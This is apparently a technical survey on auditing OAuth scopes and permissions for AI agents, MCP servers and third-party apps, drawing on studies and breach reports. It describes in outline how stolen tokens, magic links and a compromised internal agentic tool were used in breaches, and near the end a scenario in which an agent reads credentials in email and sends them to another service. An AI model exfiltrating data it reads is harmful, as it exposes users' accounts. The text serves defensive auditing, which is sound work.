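The `bigquery` scope covers about half as many methods as the read-only scope, but more than twice as many that change state. Someone worried about deleted tables would probably choose the read-only scope, while someone worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery` because it reaches fewer services.

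Such reversals are fairly common. Xu compared competing grants on four measures: methods authorised, state-changing methods, services reached, and whether the grant includes any administrative functions. In 43 of 150 Google pairs (28.7 per cent), one grant scored higher than the other on at least one measure and lower on another. The same was true of 23.4 per cent of Graph pairs for delegated work access and 15.7 per cent for application access.

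Those figures include a pair once for each task it appears in. If each pair is counted only once, Google's rate falls to 22.6 per cent and the Graph rates rise to 30.7 and 23.7 per cent. The results therefore don't show which vendor has more reversals.

Google also offers a scope called `bigquery.readonly`, which may resolve the BigQuery dilemma. Presumably at least one method in the task doesn't accept it, because otherwise it would cover the whole task with less access than `bigquery`, and `bigquery` wouldn't be minimal. A tool that can do without that method could use `bigquery.readonly` instead of either broader scope.

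### The 61 "changes" under a read-only scope

A scope with "read-only" in its name authorises 61 methods that Xu counted as changes. The counting rule probably explains at least some of them. Xu treated GET methods as reads and methods using any other HTTP verb as changes. Google also uses POST for reads that need to send a long request, so Xu excluded methods whose names looked like reads, but a read method with an unusual name could still have been counted as a change.

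The paper doesn't list the 61 methods, but BigQuery's `jobs.query` is plausibly one of them. It is a POST method that runs a query in SQL, the standard database language. According to Google's documentation, it accepts any one of four scopes, including `bigquery.readonly` and `cloud-platform.read-only`. A query can just count the rows in a table, but it can also contain an `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` statement, and the response has a field for the number of rows these affected.

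`jobs.query` can delete data, but perhaps not with every scope it accepts. Looker, Google's reporting software, began requesting read-only BigQuery scopes in version 24.20. Google Cloud notes that users of these connections can't run write operations in SQL Runner, the part of Looker where they type their own queries. This suggests that BigQuery checks the query and rejects a `DELETE` from a read-only token. But Looker itself could be blocking the query, and the documentation doesn't mention `cloud-platform.read-only`. An auditor could check by trying to insert a row into a test table with a token that has only that scope.

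If BigQuery does refuse to delete rows under a read-only scope, a table of scopes and methods is too coarse. It can show that both `bigquery` and `bigquery.readonly` authorise `jobs.query`, but not that only `bigquery` allows the method to delete rows. The auditor should therefore assign a consequence class to each combination of scope and method. `jobs.query` would count as irreversible with `bigquery`, and as reading with a read-only scope once a test had confirmed the refusal.

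Some of the 61 may be real but minor changes, such as turning on mailbox notifications, which `gmail.readonly` allows. An agent with a read-only token could also run up a bill, because BigQuery charges projects on its on-demand plan for the data that each query processes. A tool can set a maximum number of billed bytes in its request, but the scope doesn't require it.

The two BigQuery scopes would still conflict if the 61 were all reads. The read-only scope would then allow no changes, and the contrast with `bigquery` would be even sharper. When Xu dropped the exclusion for reading methods and counted everything except GET as a change, the overall share of reversals on Google rose only from 28.7 to 29.3 per cent. This tested a looser rule, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone checked the methods by hand and removed more of them.

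The counting rule matters a great deal for approval decisions, however. A program that treated every POST request as a change would ask a human to approve every BigQuery query, including those that only count rows.

### Microsoft's levels and Google's categories

Microsoft's Graph file ranks almost every permission by risk, with a `privilegeLevel` from 1 to 4, but Xu found that two permissions at the same level can give access to very different numbers of endpoints. For example, an application that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use either of two level 4 permissions, `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which gives access to 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which gives access to 11.

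The level may well be right in both cases. An application that can create permission grants may be able to increase what applications are allowed to do, even if the permission covers only 11 endpoints. Microsoft similarly warns that an application with a permission to manage credentials, such as `Application.ReadWrite.All`, can act as other applications and use their privileges. An auditor who ranked permissions by the number of endpoints would therefore rate some of the most dangerous ones too low.

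The level is coarse, which is its main weakness. To test how often it separates grants, Xu gave each grant the highest level of any permission in it. In the two main Graph modes, 67.4 and 74.4 per cent of the competing minimal grants had equal levels. That might be reasonable, since neither grant is smaller. But the levels were also equal for about 61 per cent of the pairs in which one grant contained everything in the other and more. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only 100 such pairs in one mode and 72 in the other, but equal levels are clearly poor evidence that two grants carry equal risk.

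Whether a permission requires an administrator's consent adds some information. Among the competing grants for delegated work access, Xu found 148 pairs in which only one grant needed that consent, and in 90 of those pairs both grants had the same level.

A scale built from HTTP verbs will probably produce more ties. Xu tried this with a five-step scale modelled on FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need. The version that used only verbs gave the same score to 92.0 per cent of competing pairs on Google and to 89.0 and 92.0 per cent in the two main Graph modes. This is partly because a grant takes the score of its most powerful method, so a single delete method can give a small grant the same score as a huge one. The ceiling has the same weakness, so it can show whether a grant needs supervision but often not which of two grants to choose.

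Google's three categories (non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted) determine how much verification an application needs before it can use people's data. Google's *OAuth App Verification* says that an application with only non-sensitive scopes can skip this verification, while one that requests sensitive or restricted scopes must complete it. For restricted scopes, Google's *Restricted scope verification* says the developer must also show that the application is a permitted type and undergo additional reviews.

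The degree of access, such as read-only or read and write, influences whether Google classes a scope as "restricted". But Google's categories reflect data exposure, so a classifier that treated "sensitive" as the middle consequence class would wrongly label `gmail.send` a reversible change.

Organisations can also assign labels themselves. Microsoft's *Configure permission classifications* describes how administrators can rate permissions low, medium or high according to their organisation's policies and risk evaluations, then use the ratings to decide which permissions users may approve. Someone who knows what the company's mailboxes contain is better placed than a vendor to rate access to them. But administrators can currently classify only delegated permissions that don't require admin consent, so the ratings exclude all application permissions.

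### Using names and levels in a classifier

A classifier that sorts calls by consequence class has to start somewhere, and a scope's name is a reasonable first guess if the mistakes are cheap. Since an unnecessary approval costs less than a missed deletion, the defaults should be pessimistic:

- **`readonly` or `Read`:** Assume reading, but check every method under the scope that doesn't use GET before letting calls run unsupervised.
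- **`Create`:** Assume at least a reversible change. Creating a user account, for example, is outward-facing if it gives someone new access.
- **`ReadWrite`, `manage` or `edit`:** Assume that the scope allows deletion until the vendor's method list shows otherwise. A description that doesn't mention deletion is weaker evidence, because descriptions can be incomplete.
- **No operation in the name, as with `repo` or `bigquery`:** Assume the worst that the service can do.

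A vendor's level should only make these guesses stricter. If Microsoft assigns level 4 to a permission, it makes sense to ask for approval even if its name sounds harmless. A low level doesn't justify skipping the check, particularly since Microsoft's overview of Graph permissions doesn't explain what the levels measure.

The choice between two minimal grants depends on what else the agent can do, so names and levels aren't enough to decide it. If an agent reads untrusted web pages and can send messages, `cloud-platform.read-only` could let an attacker steal data from 27 services, so `bigquery` may be the better choice even though it allows deletion. For an agent that can't send data out, `cloud-platform.read-only` is probably safer.

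## Do the scopes an application requests match what it does?

A developer may request permission to edit every calendar in a company because the application edits calendars, because a broad scope avoids asking users for consent again when a new feature arrives, or because the vendor offers nothing narrower. The request looks the same in each case. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing what applications request with what they need, but need is hard to observe from outside, so each study uses a substitute for it.

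### Comparing Microsoft 365 applications with similar ones

Longo and colleagues assumed that applications with similar jobs should need similar permissions. They had both a description and a permission list for 1,069 Microsoft 365 applications, which they grouped by description using a topic model called BERTopic. The model converts each description into numbers that reflect its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. This produced 24 topics, from file management (122 applications) down to legal AI assistants (12).

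Requests varied widely even within a topic. Almost 40 per cent of the 19 AI translation tools requested a single permission, usually one for switching a participant's incoming audio in a meeting, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. Tools that look much the same to a user can therefore differ greatly in what they are permitted to do.

Three standard anomaly detectors then compared the permission lists within each topic. One draws a boundary around most of the applications, another finds applications with few close neighbours, and the third measures how easily random splits separate an application from the rest. All three flagged the same 139 applications, 13 per cent of the total.

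Requiring all three detectors to agree was sensible, because each flagged many applications on its own. Nobody had a list of real suspicious applications to tune the detectors on, so the researchers made artificial ones by removing common permissions from some applications and adding rare ones. At the chosen settings, the detectors caught between 61 and 91 per cent of the altered applications but also flagged 31 to 39 per cent of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered applications may really have been unusual, so the 31 to 39 per cent isn't purely an error rate.

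To show an administrator why an application stands out, Longo and colleagues give each of its permissions a surprise score. If a fraction p of the N applications in a topic request a permission, the score for an application that requests it is

S = log(1/p) / log N

A permission's score ranges from 0, if every application in the topic requests it, to 1, if no other application does. If the application lacks the permission, 1 − p replaces p. For example, Seismic for Outlook, a sales tool in the file management topic, can read the organisation's whole directory. That permission scores 0.71, which means about four of the topic's 122 applications request it.

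The formula measures only how rare a permission is among similar applications. A permission to delete channels in one team can score 1, while a permission to read everyone's messages scores 0 if all similar applications also request it.

### What the model and the human reviewers found

Longo and colleagues next checked whether unusual requests were also risky. For each detector, they took the 65 most unusual and 65 least unusual applications, spread across the topics, and gave GPT-5.2 their descriptions and permission lists. The model labelled most of the unusual applications "Coherent, Risky" and most of the ordinary ones "Coherent, Safe".

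In a typical risky case, the permission suited the job but covered too much data. Mindomo, a mind-mapping application, has to save files and requests `Files.ReadWrite.All`. The paper describes this as access to every file in the organisation, which is true of the application permission but not the delegated one. The paper doesn't specify which Mindomo holds.

Comparing an application with similar ones fails when the whole category requests too much. HubSpot and Applauz, both described as notification tools, request permission to read Teams conversations. GPT-5.2 flagged this as incoherent and risky, but the detectors ranked both among the least unusual applications because many other notification tools request the same access.

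Anomaly detection can also flag applications from careful developers. GPT-5.2 rated 13 to 15 of the most unusual applications safe, mostly because they used resource-specific consent, which limits an application to one team or chat. The detectors treated this type of consent as an anomaly because so few applications use it.

The researchers also inspected eight flagged applications by hand, in a blind review:

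| Application | Stated purpose | What stood out | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker | Managing time off | Editing everyone's calendars, changing mail settings | Excessive |
| Seismic for Outlook | Sales content and meetings | Reading the whole directory | Excessive |
| monday.com | Project management | Access to users' login methods | Excessive |
| Officely | Booking desks | Changing chat membership, deleting chat messages | Excessive |
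| TeamOrgChart | Organisation charts | Only five basic sign-in permissions | Too few |
| Brochesia | Remote technical help | Creating and deleting channels in one team | Acceptable |
| Vizerto | Answering business questions | Sending messages in a chat | Acceptable |
| Podio | Building workflows | Changing files and contacts | Acceptable |

The paper reports excessive permissions in six of the eight cases, but its descriptions of the individual applications support this in only four. It doesn't count how many of the 139 flagged applications request too many permissions and how many request too few, and eight selected cases are too few to estimate either number.

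Two cases show why an administrator should read the actual grant before acting on a score. The paper's discussion of monday.com mentions a permission to change login methods, but its table of the application's most unusual permissions lists the read-only version. The application may hold both, but a classifier would put them in different consequence classes. Vacation Tracker's calendar permission scored only 0.30, which corresponds to roughly 30 per cent of the 59 applications in its topic, so permissions with that name are fairly common there. But Vacation Tracker holds the application version, which is worrying because it covers every user, and a score based on names would not reflect this.

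TeamOrgChart's permissions allow little more than reading the profile of the user who signs in, which doesn't seem enough to draw an organisation chart. It might rely on an uploaded file or a second credential.

The detectors in this study compared permission lists with each other, and GPT-5.2 and the reviewers compared them with descriptions, but nobody watched an application run. An unusual request is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and there may be a good one. For instance, Vacation Tracker might add approved leave to employees' calendars without mentioning it in its marketplace description.

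*OAuthHub* (2026) proposes a program on the user's device to limit the data that applications receive. Its analysis of 62 applications from Google's Workspace marketplace found that most requested read and write access to a whole resource but needed only a small part of the data. Notability, for example, requested extensive write access to Google Drive, although it only had to modify certain folders or file types. The analysis is limited because the researchers installed the applications to see what access they requested, but inferred what access they needed from their descriptions.

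An administrator can reasonably use how rare a permission is among similar applications to decide which applications to review first. Rarity shouldn't affect which calls need approval, because a permission to delete every chat message is just as dangerous when all similar applications have it.

### Applications without a permission list

An automatic classifier can't calculate a ceiling for an application whose permissions are unavailable. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 applications when Longo and colleagues crawled it in September 2025, but its public interface showed no permissions. In the Teams catalogue, 347 of about 2,800 applications had any entry in the permission field, as did 221 of 1,222 in the SharePoint store.

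The researchers' test installations supplied the missing information for only 432 applications. Sometimes the consent step failed for no clear reason, and some applications first required the user to register on the developer's own website. Others requested no permissions.

An empty field can mean that an application requests nothing or that the store doesn't disclose what it requests. A classifier that treats every empty field as "no permissions" would give its mildest rating to applications whose permissions are undisclosed. It should return "unknown" instead, and a cautious approval policy would treat "unknown" as severe until someone obtains the list of granted scopes.

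Missing permission lists also distort the comparison with similar applications. The 1,069 applications include those that disclosed their permissions, those that installed without trouble, and those that one university already used. A permission that is rare among them may be common in the rest of the marketplace. The problem is worst for topics with few applications. Among 12 legal assistants, one application changes a permission's share by about 8 percentage points.

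There is even less evidence for MCP servers, since no one seems to have published a count of the scopes they request. The scan by Li and colleagues counted functions in source code rather than scopes. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined how 7,973 live servers check who is connecting. It found that 2,428 (30 per cent) used OAuth and 2,312 (29 per cent) used fixed tokens or API keys. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380 had no OAuth. The samples differ, which may explain the gap, but most servers in both have no OAuth scopes for an auditor to read.

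Even where MCP servers do use OAuth, a count of requested scopes could be misleading, because the client, the software that connects to the server, may choose them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a server indicate which scopes a resource requires, so that clients don't request more. The required scopes may differ from the server's published list of supported scopes. An issue report at GitLab, a code-hosting company, cites a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made it request every scope on the authorisation server's list instead of those for the resource. Requests made because of this bug would reveal very little about the tool.

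### Where the 18.5 per cent figure comes from

*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) states that 18.5 per cent of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. It cites *Everybody’s Looking for SSOmething* (Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen, 2023), a narrower study of website logins that measured something different.

In October 2021, Dimova and colleagues crawled 100,000 popular websites and found 6,211 that let visitors log in through another company, such as Facebook or Google. On 1,151 of these (18.53 per cent), at least one login button requested more than the minimum the company allowed sites to request. Some sites may need the extra scopes. For example, a dating site that requests a user's age would count towards the 18.53 per cent even if it has to check that its users are adults.

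The figure also depends heavily on Twitter, which accounted for 491 of the 1,151 sites. Twitter offered only three levels of access: read-only, read and write, and read and write plus direct messages. Three quarters of the sites with a Twitter login requested one of the two higher levels.

To find out whether sites needed the extra scopes, Dimova and colleagues picked 100 sites that requested them, reduced each request to the minimum and tried to log in:

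- On 65 sites, the login worked as usual.
- On 24, the site asked the user for the missing information after login. When the researchers repeated the login with all the scopes, 8 of these sites still asked for it.
- On 11, the login failed or the site displayed an error.

If the 65 per cent held for all 1,151 sites, about 12 per cent of sites with an OAuth login would request scopes they could do without at login. That figure is closer to what Louck and colleagues claim, but it probably overestimates how many sites request unnecessary scopes. The researchers looked only at the first page after login, so a site that used its Twitter permission later to post a tweet would have passed the test with that permission removed.

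Comparing Facebook and Google logins provides better evidence of convenience. Of the 487 sites that offered both, 136 requested the user's birthday through Facebook and only 30 through Google, although both companies made it available. A site presumably offers the same service with either login, so many of the sites that requested birthdays through Facebook probably didn't need them.

Some requests also had no effect. About 28 per cent of the sites with Facebook logins examined by hand requested scopes they apparently had no access to, possibly because they hadn't passed Facebook's review. Facebook then asked users only for the minimum scopes. An auditor who relied on the requested scopes would have overestimated what these sites could do.

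### Unused permissions that still work

IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs rules that connect online services and devices, such as turning off the oven when the smoke alarm goes off. It connects to each service through a channel, which has a fixed menu of events that can start a rule and actions that a rule can take. The menu makes it easier to establish which methods a channel needs, because it needs only those that the listed events and actions require.

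Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, recorded the authorisation requests of 128 channels. In 107 of them, the scope was empty, generic or simply `ifttt`, so its name revealed nothing about what it allowed. The researchers therefore tested the tokens themselves:

1. They obtained a token with the same scope as IFTTT's, for example by registering their own application and requesting that scope.
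2. They called each of the service's methods with this token and again with an invalid one. The arguments were random, so a call could fail even with a valid token. If the two error messages differed, they could work out whether the valid token had permission to use the method.
3. They compared the methods the token could use with those that the channel's menu might need.

In a test of 941 methods across 24 channels, 18 channels could use methods they didn't need, an average of 26 each. Across all 24, about two thirds of the methods that the tokens allowed weren't needed for any feature the channels offered.

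The paper's abstract gives the result as 75 per cent of IFTTT's channels, but the figure is 18 of the 24 channels tested, and IFTTT had 297. The 24 weren't a random sample, because they included all 16 device channels that the researchers could test in depth. For the channels tested, however, the count is conservative. The researchers counted a method as needed if any of the channel's events or actions might use it, while a person with one rule needs only one event and one action. The average channel offered 3.5 events and 2 actions.

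The conference version omits the count and describes three channels in detail. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) explains that IFTTT left file deletion off its Google Drive menu because it considered deletion too risky. But a token with the scopes IFTTT requested could delete files. The channel for MyFox, a home security system, could arm and disarm the alarm, and its token could also stop the cameras from recording. MyFox offered no scopes, so IFTTT had to request full access.

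IFTTT didn't delete files in Google Drive, but a thief with its token could have. Similarly, an agent's tool may only upload files but have a scope that also allows deletion. If developers often request more access than they need, the scope is weak evidence that the tool deletes anything, but an assessment of what the grant permits still has to include deletion. The developer may explain that the scope is left over from an abandoned feature, which might remove any suspicion about their intentions, but anyone who obtains the token can still delete the files.

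## When can a call do more than its scope suggests?

A list of every method that IFTTT's Google Drive token could use would have shown an auditor that the token could delete files. But such a list leaves out effects that happen in another system or depend on a credential the auditor hasn't seen. A token's permissions limit only what the service does directly in response to a request, so a token that permits only mild actions can still lead to severe harm.

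### Reading mail to get into other accounts

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Some skip the password and email a "magic link" that logs in whoever opens it. So anyone who can read a mailbox can often get into its owner's other accounts. In the toy mailbox, `mail.view` authorises only `list` and `open`, but `open` is enough to read a login link.

An attacker used this method in May 2026 against Composio, a company that connects AI agents to other services. According to Composio's incident report (2026), the attacker used some employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to auxiliary systems by magic link. The company doesn't specify which scopes the tokens held, but permission to read mail would have been enough, because anyone can usually request a login link by entering an email address. Composio revoked the tokens and recommended turning off magic links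 for such systems.

Business records can contain credentials too. Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, can connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. In August 2025, someone used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce over at least ten days. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how the thief ran queries to count a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of records. The thief then searched the copies for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. The investigators concluded that the thief mainly wanted to harvest credentials.

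Support cases are likely to contain credentials, because customers paste in logs and settings when they ask for help. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects websites, searched the support cases stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens, so the thief had obtained credentials by reading support records. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

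The Drift tokens were not strictly read-only, since the thief also deleted query jobs, apparently to hide the activity. But the thief didn't need to delete anything to copy and search the records, so a token that could only read them would probably have allowed the theft.

Limits on which data a token covered did help. On 9 August, the thief used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say that only accounts set up to work with Drift were exposed, and that the thief could not have reached others in the same organisations.

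### What the Vercel breach adds

The breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, began with a token that had broad permissions. A Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office tool made by Context AI and had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). Context AI believes an intruder in its systems stole OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.

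According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a website's programs read when they run. Neither company explains how the token led to control of the Google account or which scopes "Allow All" included, so the case can't show what an attacker could have done with a token that only allowed reading mail.

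The last step does show how a label can make reading look safer than it is. The attacker read variables that Vercel classed as "non-sensitive", which meant that its systems could decrypt them to readable text. The values could still be secrets, so Vercel told customers to replace any API keys, database credentials or signing keys stored this way. A permission called "read non-sensitive variables" would have sounded low-risk to an auditor, but it could have exposed the credentials for a customer's database.

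Some read methods return credentials by design. Since the breach, Composio's method for looking up a connected account, such as a user's GitHub account, has hidden the account's access token even if the customer has turned off the setting that masks secrets. Before that, it seems the response could include the token. If so, an auditor who classed the method as read-only would have missed that the caller could use the token to access the connected account directly.

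An auditor can learn from vendor documentation that a scope allows reading support cases, but not whether a customer has pasted a password into one. To find out, the account's owner has to search the data, as Cloudflare did. Larsen and colleagues recommend looking for the characters that begin an Amazon key and words such as "password", and running a program that scans for secrets. To check for login links, the owner can request one from each service the company uses and see whether it arrives in the mailbox the agent reads.

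### Does a read-only scope still help?

A read-only scope still excludes direct writes. Someone with a `mail.view` token can't use it to erase the mailbox or send messages, even if the mail contains passwords. To do more than leak the mail, they need to find a credential that still works and have a way to use it on another service.

An agent that makes a mistake often lacks the means to exploit what it reads. An inbox summariser with no other tools and no ability to run commands may read a login link but can't open it. A thief who has stolen the summariser's token can open the link on any computer. The read-only scope is therefore a much better guide to the harm a confined agent could do by accident than to the harm a thief could do with its token.

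Adding a second reading tool can weaken this protection. If the summariser can also fetch web pages, it can open links it finds in the mail, and opening some of them may confirm an order or approve a request. The mail token hasn't changed, and most people would class both tools as reading.

It is therefore reasonable to let a confined agent read without asking for approval while still treating its token as a dangerous secret. A read-only token for the finance director's mailbox deserves the same protection as a password, because anyone who can read the mailbox may be able to use a reset email to change a password.

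### The server between the agent and the service

An MCP server often sits between the agent and the service. The agent's token then limits what the MCP server will do for the agent. The server accesses the service with a separate upstream credential, and the agent's token doesn't show what that credential allows.

Sentry makes software that records errors in other companies' programs, and its MCP server lets agents search those records and update them. Sentry's *OAuth Architecture* describes two separate OAuth systems:

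1. The agent's software asks the MCP server for access, and the user approves permissions on the MCP server's own consent page.
2. The MCP server sends the user's browser to Sentry's main login system. The user logs in, and the MCP server receives a Sentry token.
3. The MCP server issues its own token to the agent's software, with the Sentry token encrypted inside.
4. When the agent calls a tool, its software presents the MCP token. The server decrypts the Sentry token and uses it to send a request to Sentry's API.

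An older version of Sentry's *Permissions and Scopes* explains how the two tokens' permissions could differ. Users chose a permission level for the agent, with read-only as the default. The MCP server still requested "all necessary scopes" from Sentry, but it offered only the tools that matched the user's choice and checked the permissions again at each call.

If "necessary" means necessary for all the tools, the MCP server held a token that could create projects even when the user had chosen read-only. Sentry's API would then have accepted a request to create one, so keeping the agent read-only depended on the server's filter.

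Sentry has since deprecated the settings for these scopes in favour of "skills", which are groups of tools. According to the current documentation, users of the hosted server can also select tool groups when they sign in, to keep the model's context window (the text it works with at one time) focused on relevant tools. An auditor can't determine from this selection what the upstream token permits.

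Sentry tells companies that run its software on their own machines to create a token that can write to projects, teams and events. Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, offers another MCP server for Sentry that has only read tools and requests only read scopes from Sentry.

| Resource | Sentry's read-only level, agent's token | Sentry's self-hosted setup, upstream token | Redpanda's server, upstream token |
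|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Read | Read | Read |
| Project | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Team | Read | Read and write | None |
| Event | Read | Read and write | Read |

The first column comes from the older scope system, but the comparison is still useful for choosing between the designs. If a bug in Redpanda's server let an agent request a new project, Sentry would refuse the request, but it would accept the same request made with the self-hosted token in the second column.

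The same applies to limits on data. A user can confine an agent to one Sentry project by adding the organisation and project names to the MCP server's address. The server itself applies this limit, so the user relies on its code rather than on the Sentry token's permissions.

Filtering in the MCP server still has some value. Sentry points out that the agent's software never sees the Sentry token directly, so a compromised agent can't simply take it and call the API. And since Sentry wrote both the filter and the API, its users don't have to trust an additional company, as they would with an independent intermediary.

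Composio was such an intermediary. The attacker obtained 5,001 connections to GitHub accounts and a few dozen to other services. These were only about 0.3 per cent of Composio's active connections, but the people affected could be customers of other companies. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach exposed the GitHub tokens of a small number of the agent product's customers, although it didn't affect the product's own systems. Even a thorough audit of Hyperagent could have missed where the tokens were held.

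There can be more than one intermediary. Context AI says its office tool used another company's service to let agents act in users' applications. If a token works on its own, each company that holds it is another place from which someone could steal it.

An intermediary with many customers also stores together credentials that its customers granted separately, so someone who breaks in may get the combined access of all of them. After the investigators found that the Drift thief had taken email tokens as well as Salesforce tokens, they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

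An auditor can't determine the upstream grant by testing the tool from the agent's side. If an agent with a read-only MCP token tries to create a project and fails, the auditor knows that the filter worked, but not whether Sentry would also have rejected the request. The MCP server's published OAuth details don't help either because, according to Sentry, they describe the MCP server's login system, not Sentry's.

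An auditor can learn an intermediary's upstream scopes from its documentation if they are listed there, as Redpanda's are. Otherwise, the auditor can check the consent page that the upstream service shows when a user connects, or that service's record of the grant. If the intermediary uses one shared key for all its customers, the auditor may see neither and have to ask the operator. Redpanda avoids this problem by using each user's own Sentry token.

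### Writes that set off other actions

A small write can have a large effect when another program acts on it. Suppose a company has set up its mail system so that putting the label "approved" on an invoice makes the accounts software pay it. In the toy mailbox, `label` is a reversible change because anyone with the scope can remove the label, but removing it doesn't reverse the payment.

The vendor's documentation may list the events that can start an automation. The automation is in the customer's settings, like the systems that respond to Stripe's events, and may belong to a different department from the agent. To find out what the label starts, an auditor can ask that department or apply the label to a fake invoice in a test copy of the whole setup. A test mailbox alone would show only that the label appeared.

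Composio's breach also involved automation. The attacker first gained access to an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's infrastructure and reported failures in its connectors, the programs that link Composio to other services. The attacker used that tool to get elevated access to the systems that automatically repair connectors. They then registered malicious tool definitions and eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio runs tools.

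The monitoring and reporting tool provided a way into repair systems that change running software, although its job seems to require only read access. Composio hasn't published the tool's permissions, so it is unclear whether the tool had more than it needed or the repair systems trusted it too much.

Composio reports that its attacker first got in through the monitoring tool, so the stolen Gmail tokens explain only part of the breach. Narrower Gmail scopes might have protected the auxiliary systems, but they wouldn't have stopped the attacker from getting in. In Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a security vendor treats the Vercel and Composio breaches as the same attack, with a stolen OAuth token as the way in, which fits Vercel's account but not Composio's.

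### Calls that create new authority

Some writes keep having effects after the token that made them has expired. Suppose the mail service adds a `forward` method, which creates a rule that copies all future mail to another address. Revoking the token doesn't stop the rule from sending more copies. `forward` belongs in the outward-facing class because the owner can't recall copies that have already gone out. A classifier might mislabel it as reversible because the owner can easily delete the rule.

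A call can also create something with its own permissions. The main example in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a request to a cloud provider for a new machine. The machine may come with a role that can only read the data for one task, or with an identity that has access to much more. An agent that can run programs on the machine can do whatever that role or identity allows, even if the agent's original token doesn't allow it.

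Because of this danger, AWS separates the permission to launch a machine from the permission to pass it a particular role, and Google Cloud requires a separate permission to attach an identity. An auditor who finds both kinds of permission in one grant should identify the most powerful role the agent could attach, and include everything that role allows in the ceiling on what the agent can do.

Zhu and Wang prove that records of the request and payment can't always show whether a new resource is safe. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated machine that only reads data. The payment is correct, the scope covers the request and the provider confirms delivery, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. If the records would look identical for a safe machine, any rule based only on the records must accept both machines or reject both, so it will be wrong about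 one of them. The missing information is in the provider's account of what it created.

One proposal is to quarantine each new resource until a separate program has looked up its real permissions with the provider. The agent gets a reference instead of the resource's raw credential and must send each later action through a broker, which checks the action again.

In tests of a reference implementation, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang specified these cases in advance, so the results mainly show that the implementation follows the design. The design depends on the broker controlling every route to the resource. There is no quarantine if a provider gives a working credential directly to the agent and nothing stands between the agent and the resource.

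### Permissions to grant permissions

The permission to issue grants is an extreme case of a call creating new authority, because after its first request the application may hold other permissions. That is why Microsoft's permission, which reaches only 11 endpoints, can deserve the same risk level as one that reaches 355.

To include this in the ceiling, an auditor can extend the calculation of the footprint. Let G(F) be the set of scopes that an application could obtain by using the methods in A(F). Then start with the scopes it holds now, F₀ = F, and repeat

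Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ G(Fₙ)

until the set stops growing. The ceiling is the most severe class in the footprint of the final set.

Suppose the toy mail service has a scope called `account.grants` that authorises one method, `grant`, and that this method can give the application any other scope:

| Step | Scopes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| F₀ | `account.grants` | `grant` |
| F₁ | The above, plus `mail.view`, `mail.manage` and `mail.send` | `grant`, `list`, `open`, `label`, `erase`, `send` |
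| F₂ | The same as F₁ | The same as F₁ |

The initial footprint contains one method, which might look like a reversible administrative change, but the final footprint includes erasing and sending mail. If each new grant required an administrator's approval, then without that approval G would be empty and the footprint would stay at one method. An auditor needs to know whether the service requires approval before it carries out `grant`.

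The calculation always ends if the vendor has a fixed list of scopes, because the set can grow only until it contains them all. Calls that create new accounts or machines are harder to analyze, since each may add permissions that weren't on the list. Zhu and Wang note that in the general model of access rights, whether someone can acquire a given right is undecidable, so no program can answer that question correctly for every possible system. They restrict their design to kinds of resource for which a program can answer it.

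Providers often document that a permission can be used to grant others, as Microsoft does for `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All`. An auditor can confirm this in a test organisation by comparing the application's grant before and after a call. The provider's record of the new grant is safer to rely on than the response the tool receives, which may not list everything.

### Approving reading and sending separately

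Suppose a company lets an agent publish posts on its blog without supervision. The agent has access only to public product information, so the worst likely result is an embarrassing post. Later, someone gives the agent a read-only scope for the support mailbox. Each approval seems reasonable on its own, but the agent could now publish a customer's complaint, or any password in it, on the blog.

As with `mail.view` and `mail.send` in the toy mailbox, the ceiling can't reveal this change. If c(F) is the ceiling of grant F, then for any two grants F and H,

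c(F ∪ H) = max(c(F), c(H))

so a combination is never more severe than its more severe part. The blog tool was already outward-facing, and a method's class doesn't include what the agent knows when it calls the method.

A program that enforces a rule about combinations of permissions has to check them together. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may hold permission to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. A program that checks each permission separately against a list of allowed ones would accept the pair, because both are on the list.

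Choosing the exact rule takes judgement. A strict ban on the pair would rule out an assistant that answers email, since it has to read messages and send replies. Waghmare and Sufi's second rule is less restrictive because it exempts approved destinations, but they tested it only on recorded runs.

*The modern attack chain* describes how an agent might read credentials in email and then send them to another service, without any attacker being involved. It doesn't name a case where this happened, and the vendor sells protection against such behaviour. The path is still plausible, because an agent carries what it has read into later calls, and neither service's token prevents that. A documented theft in which an attacker relied on two separately approved scopes would be stronger evidence.

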